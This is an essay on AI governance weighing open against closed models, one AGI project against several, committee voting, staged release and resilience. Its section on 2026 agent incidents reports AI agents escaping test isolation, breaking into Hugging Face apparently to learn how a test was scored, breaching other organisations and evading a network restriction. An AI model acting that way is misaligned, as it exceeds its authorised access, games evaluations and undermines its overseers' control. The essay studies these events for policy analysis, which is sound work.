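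Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He added that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who would ignore the ban. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and action against industrial-scale distillation.

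Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about who benefits from wide access. He thinks attackers could gain more than defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to deploy. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weakest here. When many programmers inspect an open program and find a flaw, they can often repair it within days, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. But Amodei says his fear about biology needs to be tested, and the one large trial so far did not confirm it for novices.

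Both sides have commercial interests. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* notes that open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a few large customers, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. OpenAI's position is particularly mixed. It signed the letter, but days earlier its head of strategic futures, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open models could be "a dystopian hellscape". In June, OpenAI had called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that this testing would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

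### Altman and LeCun on concentration

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have warned against concentrated control of AI. In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that once researchers had worked out how to make superintelligence follow human intentions, it should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2023 that if campaigns against open AI succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. He has often said that people need varied AI systems just as they need a varied press, because he expects them to get most of their information through AI assistants.

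Altman and LeCun recommend different things. Altman wants cheap and wide access, which is compatible with central control over stopping the technology. A company can give everyone access to a closed model at a low price and still decide what the model will refuse to do, what it costs and when it stops working. LeCun is concerned about that control itself, which only published weights or many competing developers would reduce.

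The argument against concentrating control is strong for everyday uses of AI, because an overcautious or biased gatekeeper would affect everyone, while a harmful answer usually hurts few people. It is weaker for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. A varied press is valuable because readers can compare newspapers and ignore a bad one, but people can't opt out of an epidemic someone else started.

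### A head start for defenders

Companies have gone furthest in restricting models that are good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). By early June the company planned to offer Mythos to all its customers within weeks.

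This temporary veto is easier to justify than a permanent one. If a company releases such a model to everyone on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find and repair them all. If software makers get the model two months earlier, they can repair many of the flaws before attackers can use it to look for them. The letter's claim that defenders need capable models is consistent with giving software makers early access, since the claim doesn't address who should have the models first.

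A head start is useful only if defenders can act on it before others catch up. Two months may be enough for a large software company that updates its products automatically, but not for a rural hospital with twenty-year-old equipment. The benefit also depends on who receives access. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A company in San Francisco choosing its partners will probably think of Microsoft and the big banks before the software that runs a small town's waterworks. Hayek's problem of local knowledge applies here too, which suggests that access should widen quickly once the most critical repairs are complete.

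An executive order of 2 June asked companies to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other partners receive them. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. However, government agencies also help choose which partners get early access. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

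By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Secrecy makes mistaken vetoes hard to correct, because a company cannot show that officials have misapplied a rule it has not seen.

### What openness protects against

The June order against Fable 5 is the best recent argument for open weights. Fortune (2026) reports that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Customers who had built a business on the model lost access overnight for reasons unrelated to them. A customer in Paris or Nairobi with a downloaded model would have been unaffected. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary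 Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). An authority that first restricts access for safety can easily add other conditions.

Openness also lets people adapt a model to conditions its developer knows nothing about. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company, and speakers of a small language can train one on texts no large company would bother to collect. People already get these benefits, while the worst harms are still predictions. However, the benefits rarely require the most dangerous abilities.

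The argument that open weights allow inspection is somewhat weaker than the letter suggests. Outsiders with the weights can run tests that a closed developer might forbid, and can examine how the model arrives at its answers. But weights are billions of numbers rather than readable instructions like an open-source program's code, so a dangerous behaviour can remain hidden even from people with full access. If outsiders find one, they cannot repair every copy. Many organisations might also build on the same popular open model, and they would then share its flaws with no central way to repair them, as happened with Log4j.

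Closing a model therefore reduces the risk from a bad release but increases the risk from a bad gatekeeper. For most models the gatekeeper is the greater risk, because a release adds little to what people can already do. But when tests show that a model gives substantial new help with attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, a veto over releasing its weights would be worth having even if it considerably reduced competition and local control. The veto could exempt less capable models, as Amodei proposes.

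Open-weight models have more need of a test before release than closed ones, because if a tester misses a danger, the company can still withdraw a closed model but not an open one. American policy has so far done the opposite. Over the summer the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times. Supporters, including Nvidia, did not want open models to face extra hurdles, which would be hardest on small developers. In November a White House official restated the administration's strong support for open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards".

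An American veto would not bind a company in Beijing. Two Republican committee chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models, but others could still get the weights. China's own choices matter more. In October its government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities. Amodei thinks China might also cooperate on tests for biological risks, because an engineered epidemic would harm China too. Without such cooperation, a veto over open weights can delay a dangerous release in the countries that have one, but when dangerous weights first come out will depend on the capable developer least willing to wait.

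## Would one advanced AI project be safer than several?

A veto over a model's release does not settle how many organisations should develop such models. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI would do almost any intellectual work at least as well as a capable person, and superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all of it. The commission wanted a national effort like the secret wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. Others would prefer one project shared by several countries, or would leave the work to competing companies.

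Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, compare one American project with several in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). They call development centralised only if a single project trains new models from scratch, so several companies under a strict regulator would still count as several projects. They find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but its other effects are mixed.

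### Racing and time for safety work

Competing developers have a reason to release models before they finish testing them. Merging the American projects would reduce that pressure, though perhaps by less than expected. Davidson and Hadshar note that teams inside one project can race each other, and that a government could regulate competing companies instead of merging them. Rivals also have some reasons to be careful. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may win customers with a safer product. A critic commenting on their essay had seen no such "race to the top", and thought few customers cared how much safety work a company did.

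The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has time to pause when its systems become dangerous, and pooling all American chips in one project might lengthen the lead. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might respond with one of its own. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead. Pooling their chips adds six months to the lead, bureaucracy subtracts two, and a new Chinese national project closes the gap by seven. The American lead then falls from nine months to six.

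A lead also improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. A government that had set up a project to beat China would find it awkward to explain why the project had paused. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American crash programme could create the rival it was meant to beat. They add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Each side may therefore misjudge who is ahead, and a government that underestimates its own lead will hurry when it could have waited.

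### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions that people use to justify a national race. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and governments understand this. If so, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous for the state that runs it, for three reasons:

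- Rivals would have strong grounds to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres.
- A system able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst possible thing to lose control of. Only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop methods of control.
- Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country, including its courts and legislature.

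Better security does not solve the first problem, because rivals who can no longer keep up by stealing the project's work have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman think the AI arms race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Many people instead think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The payoffs printed in Katzke and Futerman's paper do not quite fit a trust dilemma, because they make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races. Swapping the payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one side races gives the game they describe. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the two states.

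| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That supports the paper's claim that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. A government that expected to win safely might put it at 12, and racing would then be its best choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman answer that war, loss of control or a coup would probably spoil the victory.

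The paper's argument is strong against people who share its starting assumptions, but weaker against a government that only wants a useful lead in a technology that improves gradually. It also doesn't support having several projects, since China could fear a private American lead as much as a public one. The paper recommends a verified agreement that nobody will build superintelligence, which neither one project nor several would provide.

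### Security against theft

A single project gives thieves fewer places to break into, and a government would probably protect it with its best security. Suppose five separate projects each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one theft that year is 41%. A single project would therefore be safer from theft unless its own risk were above 41%, about four times the risk at each of the five.

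Attackers might try harder to steal model weights from a single project, because they would have much more to gain. Davidson and Hadshar expect such a project to attract more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. It would also have more staff and buildings than any one company, giving attackers more possible ways in. They think merging projects is more likely to keep the weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

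A government could also demand high security from several companies, and the companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply. Davidson and Hadshar say they are not security experts, and they count this among the main ways their best guess could be wrong. If a government could protect only one project, the case for merging would be much stronger.

### One bad apple or one good one?

Several projects can try several methods of keeping AI under control, but each is also another chance to build something nobody can control. The critic who commented on Davidson and Hadshar's essay compared extra projects to extra draws from Bostrom's urn. The critic thinks one bad draw could be fatal because it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it. One of the essay's coauthors replied that a single responsible developer might prevent disaster by sharing a reliable method of control, finding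 convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, or showing that careful development can be profitable.

The author's own example was five projects of which two solve the problem of control, compared with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. The chance of disaster depends on which kind of apple matters more:

| | Five projects, two of which succeed | One project with a 40% chance |
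|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough for disaster | 100% | 60% |
| One success is enough to prevent disaster | 0% | 60% |

The author thought the second row better described AI at the time and for the next few years. Once AI was able to design weapons that could end the world, the first row might apply instead. Here a single technology moves from contained to spreading harm as it improves, so a country that chose several projects for good reasons could find a few years later that those reasons no longer applied.

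One project's success can save the others only if they learn of it and copy it. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and thought that very few people could check a technical argument that a system was safe. A single project's teams could share everything, but its managers would have to decide which methods to fund. Xerox backed photocopying when most other office-equipment companies saw no market for it, but if a single project wrongly rejected a method, there might be no one else to back it. Competition gives less protection against such mistakes if all the companies use similar methods, and the correlated errors of their models suggest that many do.

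### Who would correct the leader?

If one of several companies misjudges a risk, people at the others have the expertise to notice and a commercial reason to say so. If there were only one project, most of the people who understood its systems well enough to criticise them would work for it. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a single project to have closer ties to the government, which would make each less able to act as a check on the other. The project would have less need to sell its best models, so outsiders would have fewer chances to test them. Hidden loyalties, meaning biases that make an AI system secretly serve its developers, would be harder to expose.

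*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes another check that concentration could remove. So far, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. A leader with AI systems that did this work and obeyed only the leader would need far fewer people. The report is about deliberate seizures of power, but honest mistakes would also last longer. In China's famine, local people at least saw the hunger, even though many were afraid to report it. A project run mainly by obedient AI systems might have hardly anyone in a position to see a mistake.

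A well-designed project could include some of these checks. For instance, many companies could adapt and sell its models, and the law could limit its power to lobby or to buy other businesses. Davidson and Hadshar point out that such limits are policies, which a government can reverse, whereas a company with competitors has to win customers to survive. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it was very powerful.

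Davidson and Hadshar's best guess depends heavily on how they weigh the danger of AI escaping human control against the other dangers. They put the chance of disaster from such an escape below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project. The case for one project would also be stronger if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China couldn't keep up with a merged American effort. Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and that seems right.

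### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed design for a good version of a single project. It is a work in progress, with a warning that many of the specifics are probably wrong. It bases the project on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the training. Countries that stayed out but stopped training such models would receive cheap access to the project's models and a share of the profits.

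The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could therefore block a major decision. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all the shares on offer, the United States could end up with just over two-thirds of the remaining votes, and would then need only the consent of two-thirds of the founders to make a major decision.

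Two physical safeguards support the voting rules. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres with switches, and each country would hold an encrypted part of the model weights, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards would make it harder for the United States to take over the project after it succeeded. But half of the data centres would be on American soil, where the United States could disconnect the switches. The switches would also cause some errors of omission. If each of the nine governments had a 2% chance a year of shutting down the project without good reason, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 17%.

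Compared with a project run by the United States alone, an international project would limit any single country's power and might have a longer lead, but it would be slower and would have to keep secrets among more people. Compared with regulated companies, it would probably reduce racing and improve security, but also concentrate power and try fewer ideas. Forethought tentatively ranks it as the best feasible option, but its main doubt is whether it is better than regulated companies. The case for an international project is stronger if it replaces a national project than if it replaces a competitive industry. The main objection to mandates also applies to the ban on training outside the project, because people who needed the most advanced AI could get it from only one place.

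Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially valuable technology together. But Intelsat's monopoly did not last. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001. Competition in telephone calls did little harm, but competition in AGI would restart the race that a joint AGI project was meant to end.

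*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes one or more ventures that anyone in the world can invest in, under rules set by a government. This would be easier to arrange than a merger because it is close to how the industry already works. Open investment would spread the profits, but small shareholders can rarely stop a company from doing something dangerous.

### One AI or many?

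Vitalik Buterin set out both sides in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The case for one central AI is that somebody could switch it off if it became dangerous, and that countries and companies would not race to build their own. In a milder version, the central AI would do one thing to make the world safer, such as building up defences against other AI systems, and then shut down. Under the alternative, "polytheistic AI", every country, and perhaps every company and person, would have its own AI. Nobody could dominate the rest because everyone else would have a similar system.

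Buterin thinks political theory clearly favours many AI projects over one, at least judging by experience from before superintelligence. He suggests that people who would trust their own government with a central AI should imagine a randomly chosen major government controlling it instead. His doubt about having many projects is that one system might pull ahead of the others.

That depends on how AI improves. If every system grows at the same steady rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. If more capable systems also improve faster, a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two systems start with capabilities of 110 and 100. In the first case, both grow at 10% a year. In the second, the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, so a system at 100 grows at 10% a year and a system at 200 grows at 20%.

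| Year | Steady growth: leader and follower | Ratio | Accelerating growth: leader and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 and 100 | 1.1 | 110 and 100 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 181 and 165 | 1.1 | 244 and 200 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 245 and 223 | 1.1 | 917 and 500 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 271 and 246 | 1.1 | 11,000 and 1,000 | 11 |

Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. If the leap raised the leader's capability from 110 to 11,000 overnight while a follower stayed at 100, the leader would be 110 times as capable as the follower.

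The follower stays about eleven months behind in both columns of the table, but under accelerating growth that delay becomes a much larger gap in capability. If the follower were only three months behind, the leader would be less than four times as capable when it reached 11,000, instead of eleven times. Having several projects is therefore more stable if something keeps the delay short. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of somewhat weaker ones. Selling weights increases the risk of theft, because every buyer is another place to steal them from. Nobody knows whether growth will accelerate like this, or whether a shortage of chips, energy or ideas will slow the leader first.

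A monopoly might also be impossible to enforce. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel argues that inspectors could police a pause only if advanced AI needs huge data centres. The same is true of a ban on rival projects. Goertzel has an interest in the argument because he is building a system meant to run on networks of ordinary computers, and he has yet to show that this system can match the leading models. He accepts that decentralisation is not automatically safe. Katzke and Futerman, on the other side of the debate, concede that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make their agreement harder to verify. A single project may therefore be easiest to enforce while AI still depends on a few huge data centres.

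### When one person is in charge

The number of people who control each project also matters. Mark Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta, whereas some other developers answer to boards and outside shareholders. Sah's argument about centralised societies applies to companies too, since one person's policy is likely to be further from the average, in either direction, than one a group has to agree on.

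Whether more variation is desirable depends on what would happen without it. Suppose we score each project's caution from 0 to 100, and a project needs at least 60 to avoid disaster. Scores follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 for projects run by groups and 20 for projects run by individuals. The table shows the chance that a project is cautious enough.

| Average caution | Run by a group | Run by one person |
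|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 31% |
| 70 | 98% | 69% |

An unusual leader is a better gamble than a group when ordinary practice is too careless, because the group will almost certainly fail. But such a leader mostly adds risk if ordinary practice is safe enough.

Individual control is a much worse gamble when there are several projects and one failure harms everyone. With an average caution of 70, the chance that five projects are all cautious enough is 89% if groups run them and 16% if individuals do. With an average of 50, the chance is below 1% either way. Developers also have more power to increase risk than to reduce it, because one company can push the technology forward alone but cannot make the others pause. An unusually reckless leader therefore does more harm than an unusually cautious one does good. High variance in caution makes most sense for a single project otherwise heading for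 disaster, or when one success would save everyone.

A sole owner who wants to stay alive and recognises that a project is dangerous could stop it faster than a committee could, and some people find individual control reassuring for this reason. But an owner too confident to recognise the danger would be just as free to ignore everyone who did.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems without authorisation. In the largest known incident, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems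 to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, the news agency Anadolu reported. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. The Meta and Google cases involved the same testing contractor.

Having four developers did not provide four layers of protection, because each company's safeguards applied only to its own agents, and an agent that got past them faced no others. OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have made the same mistake. Both relied on test environments to contain agents that they had told to hack, and the environments failed. Meta and Google may have shared a single weakness through their contractor, so it would be wrong to count their cases as two independent failures.

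This is some evidence for the view of those who criticize having several projects. If each of four developers has an independent 10% chance of such an incident in a year, the chance of at least one is 34%. But a single project that ran as many tests with the same contractor and assumptions might have had just as many incidents.

Outsiders seem to have sped up correction more than rivals did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its own report, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them. Anthropic's earliest incident became public about three months after it happened, and two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the publicity encouraged Anthropic to check its records or to publish what it found.

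Rivalry did not stop the companies from slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September they even competed on safety in a small way, when OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But OpenAI's first correction was not enough to prevent another incident on 20 September, when one of its agents got around a network restriction during training, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause, while Anthropic launched a new model two days after the incident. Each pause applied to only one company, whereas the head of a single project could have stopped all such work with one order.

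It is less certain that the head of a single project would have given the order, or that the public would have known there was a reason to. Hugging Face would still have noticed the break-in, but a government that ran the project could have classified the cause, and METR might never have seen the records. The scrutiny in 2026 came from a victim that was free to speak and from investigators whom OpenAI allowed to look, not from competing companies. With a single project, the law would need to guarantee that victims could speak and outsiders could investigate, and it would need to be in place before anything went wrong.

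## Can control be divided to reduce both kinds of error?

Giving outsiders a legal right to investigate a project divides control over it without breaking the project up. People can also divide control by sharing a decision among several judges, by giving several authorities power over the same activity, or by releasing a technology in stages. Most ways of reducing errors of commission cause more errors of omission, so an arrangement that reduces both is especially useful.

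### Two votes out of three

A committee can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose, as before, that an evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Three such evaluators judge each project independently, and it goes ahead if at least two approve. All three approve a good project 51.2% of the time, and exactly two approve it 38.4% of the time, so the committee passes 89.6% of good projects. By the same calculation, it passes 21.6% of bad ones. The last two columns again show the net result of examining 100 good and 100 bad projects, counting each accepted bad project as a loss of 1.

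| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net result if a good project gains 1 | Net result if a good project gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 80% | 30% | 50 | 130 |
| All three must approve | 51.2% | 2.7% | 49 | 100 |
| Any one of three can approve | 99.2% | 65.7% | 34 | 133 |
| Two of three must approve | 89.6% | 21.6% | 68 | 158 |

A three-member committee that decides by majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single evaluator, because two members who judge correctly outvote one who is mistaken. Requiring unanimity, as a hierarchy does, or letting any one member approve, as a polyarchy does, reduces only one kind of error.

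In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz work out how many votes a committee should require to approve a project. A simple majority is best if evaluators are equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random is worth nothing on average. If the mix of projects is worse, the committee should require more votes. With the numbers above and equally many good and bad projects, two votes out of three is the best rule until the loss from a bad project reaches about twice the gain from a good one. Beyond that, the committee should require unanimity. If the loss is more than 19 times the gain, even unanimous approval by three people is too weak a signal, and the committee should reject everything.

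Adding committee members helps more than tightening the voting rule. A committee of nine that required seven votes to accept a project would accept 74% of good projects and only 0.4% of bad ones. Committees do more work than hierarchies, however, because every member examines every project, whereas a hierarchy stops at the first rejection. In the example, a committee of three always makes three evaluations per project, while a three-level hierarchy averages about 1.9. But committee members can work at the same time, so Sah and Stiglitz expect a committee to cause the least delay and a hierarchy the most.

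The committee's advantage depends on its members making different mistakes. If three evaluators rely on the same flawed test, they always vote together, and the committee accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, just as one evaluator would. If they share one judgement on half of the projects and judge the rest independently, the figures are 84.8% and 25.8%, so half of the gain disappears. The model also assumes that all the members want the same thing, which isn't true if one of them hopes for more work from the applicant, however good that member's judgement is.

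### Overlapping authorities

A committee still makes one decision for everybody. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what happens when several authorities make their own decisions. She and her husband Vincent used the term "polycentric governance" for oversight by several independent, overlapping authorities.

Some of Ostrom's best evidence comes from policing. In the early 1970s, many American reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. Ostrom and her students compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis that had their own small departments with similar ones patrolled by the city's much larger force. Residents with small departments generally reported better service. Ostrom said in her Nobel lecture that, after further studies in other cities, her group had not found a single case in which a large, centralised department outperformed smaller ones in similar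 neighbourhoods. Large organisations had an advantage in specialised work such as running crime laboratories, which small departments could share.

Nobody assigned these neighbourhoods to departments at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. But the result fits Hayek's argument well. Patrolling a street takes local knowledge, unlike analysing a blood sample. Residents could also see whether the patrols were any good, and suffered if they were bad.

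That last condition fails when harm spreads. Ostrom also wrote about climate change. She favoured action at many levels, but acknowledged that strict rules in one place can push polluting firms to another, and that some places will rely on others to act. Much depends on whether the authorities overlap. Suppose three regulators each independently recognise 90% of dangerous products. If a product needs approval from all three, one dangerous product in 1,000 gets through. If it needs only one approval and its maker can apply to each regulator in turn, 27% get through. Countries that each regulate only their own developers are in the second situation when anyone can download a dangerous AI model.

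### Staged release with a right to stop

Staged release limits the size of a mistake without requiring better judgement from anyone. It also causes few errors of omission, because it delays good technologies rather than blocking them.

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. In February 2019 the company said it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text, and it published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If it had found such evidence, OpenAI could still have withheld the full model, although nobody could have recalled the smaller versions. A developer of open weights can therefore release in stages, as long as the early stages are weaker models. Giving the full model to a small group of users first would not keep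 it contained, because a single user could leak the weights.

Each stage has to be long and large enough for the harm to show. An eight-week trial of thalidomide in pregnant women would have ended before most of their babies were born. If a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000, a stage with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of producing at least one case. With 30,000 patients, the chance is 95%.

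Someone, preferably outside the team that wants to go ahead, also needs the right to stop a release. OpenAI alone decided when to move to the next stage of GPT-2's release. Giving each of several monitors a permanent veto would again let the most pessimistic one decide. A better rule may be to let any monitor pause a release briefly but require a majority to prolong the pause. Suppose five monitors each have a 5% chance a year of raising a false alarm, independently. They will cause a needless pause in about 23% of years, but a majority will wrongly prolong one in only about 0.1%. If each monitor has a 60% chance of spotting a real danger, there is a 99% chance that at least one will, and the pause gives the others time to look at the evidence. Aircraft carriers have a similar arrangement for landings.

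### Defence without a central protector

Vitalik Buterin wants to make such permissions less necessary. He calls his approach d/acc, a play on "accelerationism" in which the "d" stands for defence, and also for decentralisation and democracy. He wants to speed up technologies that let people protect themselves without depending on a central protector. His examples include air filters, tests that detect new viruses in sewage, more secure software, and systems that let users add corrections to misleading posts. He compares the effect to living in the mountains, where communities can defend themselves and live as they choose, rather than on an open steppe, where people must conquer or be conquered.

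In terms of error, a good defence turns spreading harm into contained harm. In the earlier example of twenty regions, free choice led to disaster 88% of the time when harm could spread. A defence that confined the harm nine times in ten would cut this to about 9%. A veto that failed one time in ten achieved the same, but a veto also blocks some good technologies, and a defence blocks none. (This assumes that the defence either holds everywhere or fails everywhere.)

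The defence may arrive too late. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and companies designed vaccines within weeks, but no Western country authorised one until December. General defences such as clean indoor air avoid this delay because nobody needs to know which virus is coming. But much of the benefit of an air filter goes to other people, so individuals will buy too few. Even a society that wants to protect itself without central control may therefore need a central body to pay for these defences.

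In January 2025, Buterin wrote that if defences could not keep up, governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He suggested building large AI chips so that they would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not favour some users over others. Dividing the central veto in this way would make abuse harder, but any one of the bodies could halt everything, so the design would also be prone to needless halts.

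According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, Buterin's December 2025 essay "Balance of Power" identifies three centres of power: the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society, or the mob. People want the progress each brings but fear each becoming too strong. In the past, being slow and hard to run helped to limit large organisations. Buterin thinks technology has weakened this limit and that societies must now spread technology deliberately. One method is adversarial interoperability, which means building products that connect to a dominant company's service without its permission. For example, an independent app might let people read their friends' posts on a social network without using the network's own software.

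This would weaken one link in the hubris multiplier. People who can reject the company's choices without losing their contacts and data have a practical way to leave, so a bad design harms fewer of them. The approach is less useful for physical things. *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (Yak Collective, 2026), a digest of a study group's discussion, raises the limits of applying "software thinking" to them. A programmer can write an alternative app in a few weeks, but nobody can build an alternative chip factory that quickly. Spreading a technology also gives it to more people who might misuse it, so the policy in "Balance of Power" is safe only where the defences in d/acc work.

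### Resilience and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend a similar policy for different reasons. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies must build products with it, and people and institutions must change how they work, which takes decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, society will have time to see harms and respond.

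They therefore prefer building resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, to restricting who can have powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure by making everyone depend on a few companies. Measures that build resilience include better defences against hacking and epidemics, compulsory reporting of incidents, and protection for employees who speak out. Most of these would be worth having even if the forecast of slow change were wrong, which is a considerable strength of the proposal.

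The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed the forecast the same year, arguing that people were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies and that AI could transform AI research before the rest of the economy had adapted. In September 2026, Dario Amodei claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this had begun. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take control of computers across the internet. This is one executive's forecast, but even if he were wrong by several years, a society that needed decades to build its defences would not be ready.

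The break-in at Hugging Face in July supports both sides. The agents that broke in were taking a test at OpenAI, so hospitals' and banks' slow adoption of AI gave no protection. But Hugging Face showed resilience by noticing the attack and disclosing it. It seems reasonable to rely on resilience for harms that a society can survive and learn from, and to keep a veto for the few that it could not.

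### Outside checks on AI developers in 2026

In 2026, several people and governments tried to put outside checks on the few companies that build the most capable models. An outside check is most valuable if a body has the power to refuse, that body is independent, and its refusal binds the company. By early December, none of four prominent attempts had met all three conditions.

| Attempt | Who can say no? | Is that body independent? | Does a refusal bind? |
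|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter | Nobody | Does not apply | No |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic | The evaluators can object publicly | Partly: no financial stake, but the company chose them | No |
| White House accord | A committee of the company's own board | Partly: independent of management at best | Only within the company |
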